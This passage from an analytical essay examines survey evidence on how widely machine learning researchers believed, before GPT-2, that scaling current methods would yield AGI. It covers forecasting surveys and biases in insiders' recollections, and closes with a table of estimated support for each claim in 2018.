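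Someone who believed that scale alone would produce such a machine should have chosen neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. At most 35.5% of respondents could have chosen all three, and many of those probably chose other approaches as well. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, even though two of the four groups consisted mainly of technical researchers. The survey is a poor guide to opinion in machine learning, however, because philosophers and AGI enthusiasts made up two-thirds of the respondents. Müller and Bostrom also attached little significance to the exact list of options.

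In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, but they were not asked which methods would produce it. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. On average, the respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061.

Grace and colleagues got very different forecasts depending on how they worded the question. Respondents asked when the chance of machines being able to do every task would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. The average forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was 122 years, although machines able to do every task could presumably do every job.

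In January 2018, Greg Brockman suggested that AGI could arrive within ten years. When survey respondents were asked directly for the chance within ten years, their median answer was 1%. Part of the difference is due to definitions, since the survey question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, a higher standard than most meanings of AGI. The averaged forecast was much higher, at 10% within nine years, so a minority of respondents probably expected it far sooner than the rest.

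The date a researcher predicted for human-level AI doesn't show whether they believed in scale. Someone might give a late date because they think larger networks will be enough but the necessary computers are 50 years away. Shane Legg gave an early date, forecasting in 2009 that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s, but his forecast depended on new algorithms. Müller and Bostrom found no link worth reporting between the methods people chose and the dates they gave.

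A smaller question in the 2016 survey, about the main misunderstandings behind public worries over AI, gives a better idea of the mood. In the 74 answers that AI Impacts sorted, thirteen people wrote that others underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and only two wrote that others overestimate it. The question probably attracted sceptics, since it invited people to correct the public's fears. Even so, the answers show little of the confidence that Sutskever and Brockman expressed to Elon Musk a year or two later.

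Doubts about scale were still common in 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of the research community. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 60% expected that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic. The survey sampled 475 people, 67% from academia and 19% from companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

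The question covered every current approach to AI, not just language models. The survey also came before AI systems proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures, and opinion may have changed since. But if at most a quarter of such a group thought in 2025 that scale would probably be enough, the share was very likely smaller before GPT-2.

### Why insiders misjudge their field

The people involved were not reliable judges of how common their views were. In the 2022 survey, respondents who were completely confident in their guesses about colleagues' opinions had the largest average error of any group, 20.9 percentage points. In 2016, more than half of those asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, although the forecasts varied enormously. Statements about what "everybody" thought in 2015, including those of Sutskever and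 Amodei, are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers held a view.

Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers misjudge opinion in their field because they learn about it mostly from colleagues at the same institution, conference talks and social media, which overrepresent like-minded people or prominent and controversial voices. In 2022 the most prominent results came from very large models, and many researchers seem to have mistaken this for agreement with the strongest claims about those models. In 2017 a researcher at OpenAI would have been surrounded by unusually strong believers in scale, while one in a linguistics department might have met none.

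Success also determines who gets interviewed. Suppose that in 2015, 200 researchers staked their careers on ten ideas, with 20 people behind each idea, and all 200 were equally certain. Only one idea succeeds. Ten years later, interviewers seek out the 20 people who backed it, and all of them remember being certain and right. The interviews make conviction look like a sign of insight, although the other 180 researchers were just as certain and were wrong.

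Some of the failed convictions are documented, such as Geoffrey Hinton's faith in capsule networks and Graphcore's bet on irregular networks. Sutskever and Brockman also had high hopes for self-play, but later accounts focus far more on their belief in compute. Most failed bets left far fewer records, since researchers rarely write papers about ideas that failed, and a company that closes has no reason to publish its early memos.

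Hindsight also affects accounts of the opposition, since a founder who was right has reason to remember the critics as more numerous and more dismissive than they were. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 by a supporter, calls the idea very unpopular and reports that researchers showed remarkably little interest in GPT-3 on its release. The essay is useful evidence because it predates ChatGPT, but its author was also arguing that the field had missed something important. The author admits having expected the gains to fade before a model reached GPT-3's size, so not everyone who took scaling seriously was confident in it.

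The surviving record may also leave out people who believed in scale. Google, Baidu, DeepMind and OpenAI had the money to act on that belief and the means to publicise the results. A doctoral student with one GPU who shared it could do little about it, and would have written a thesis on something else. Even at the large laboratories, much of the evidence stayed private. Amodei never published his memo, and nothing comparable to OpenAI's court emails exists for the other laboratories.

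### Estimates for the end of 2018

No survey of machine learning researchers before GPT-2 covered all four claims, so the estimates below are rough judgments based on the available surveys and on what researchers wrote at the time.

| Claim | Probable support among machine learning researchers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More data, larger models or more compute usually improve results | A large majority | High |
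| The improvement follows a curve regular enough to forecast from | A small minority | Moderate |
| Scale with known methods is enough for fast perception | Perhaps a third to two-thirds | Low |
| Scale with known methods is enough for practically all language tasks | Below 15% | Moderate |
| Scale with few new ideas leads to AGI | A few per cent | Low for the figure, high that it was a minority |

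The first estimate is the most reliable because surveys, papers and private remarks all support it. It applies best to supervised learning, since researchers were much less sure how much they could achieve with unlabelled data. The estimate for predictability depends on how strictly one reads the claim. Many people expected steady but diminishing returns, and far fewer would have trusted a fitted curve enough to spend millions of dollars based on it.

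The estimate for AGI is the least certain because it assumes that support grew as models improved, which would make the low figures of 2022 and 2025 an upper limit for 2018. Support could have fallen among academics as companies took over the largest experiments, though no evidence from the time suggests that it started high. A few per cent would also be a sizeable group, since 3 per cent of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted is about 50 people, several times the number known to have argued for the claim at the time.
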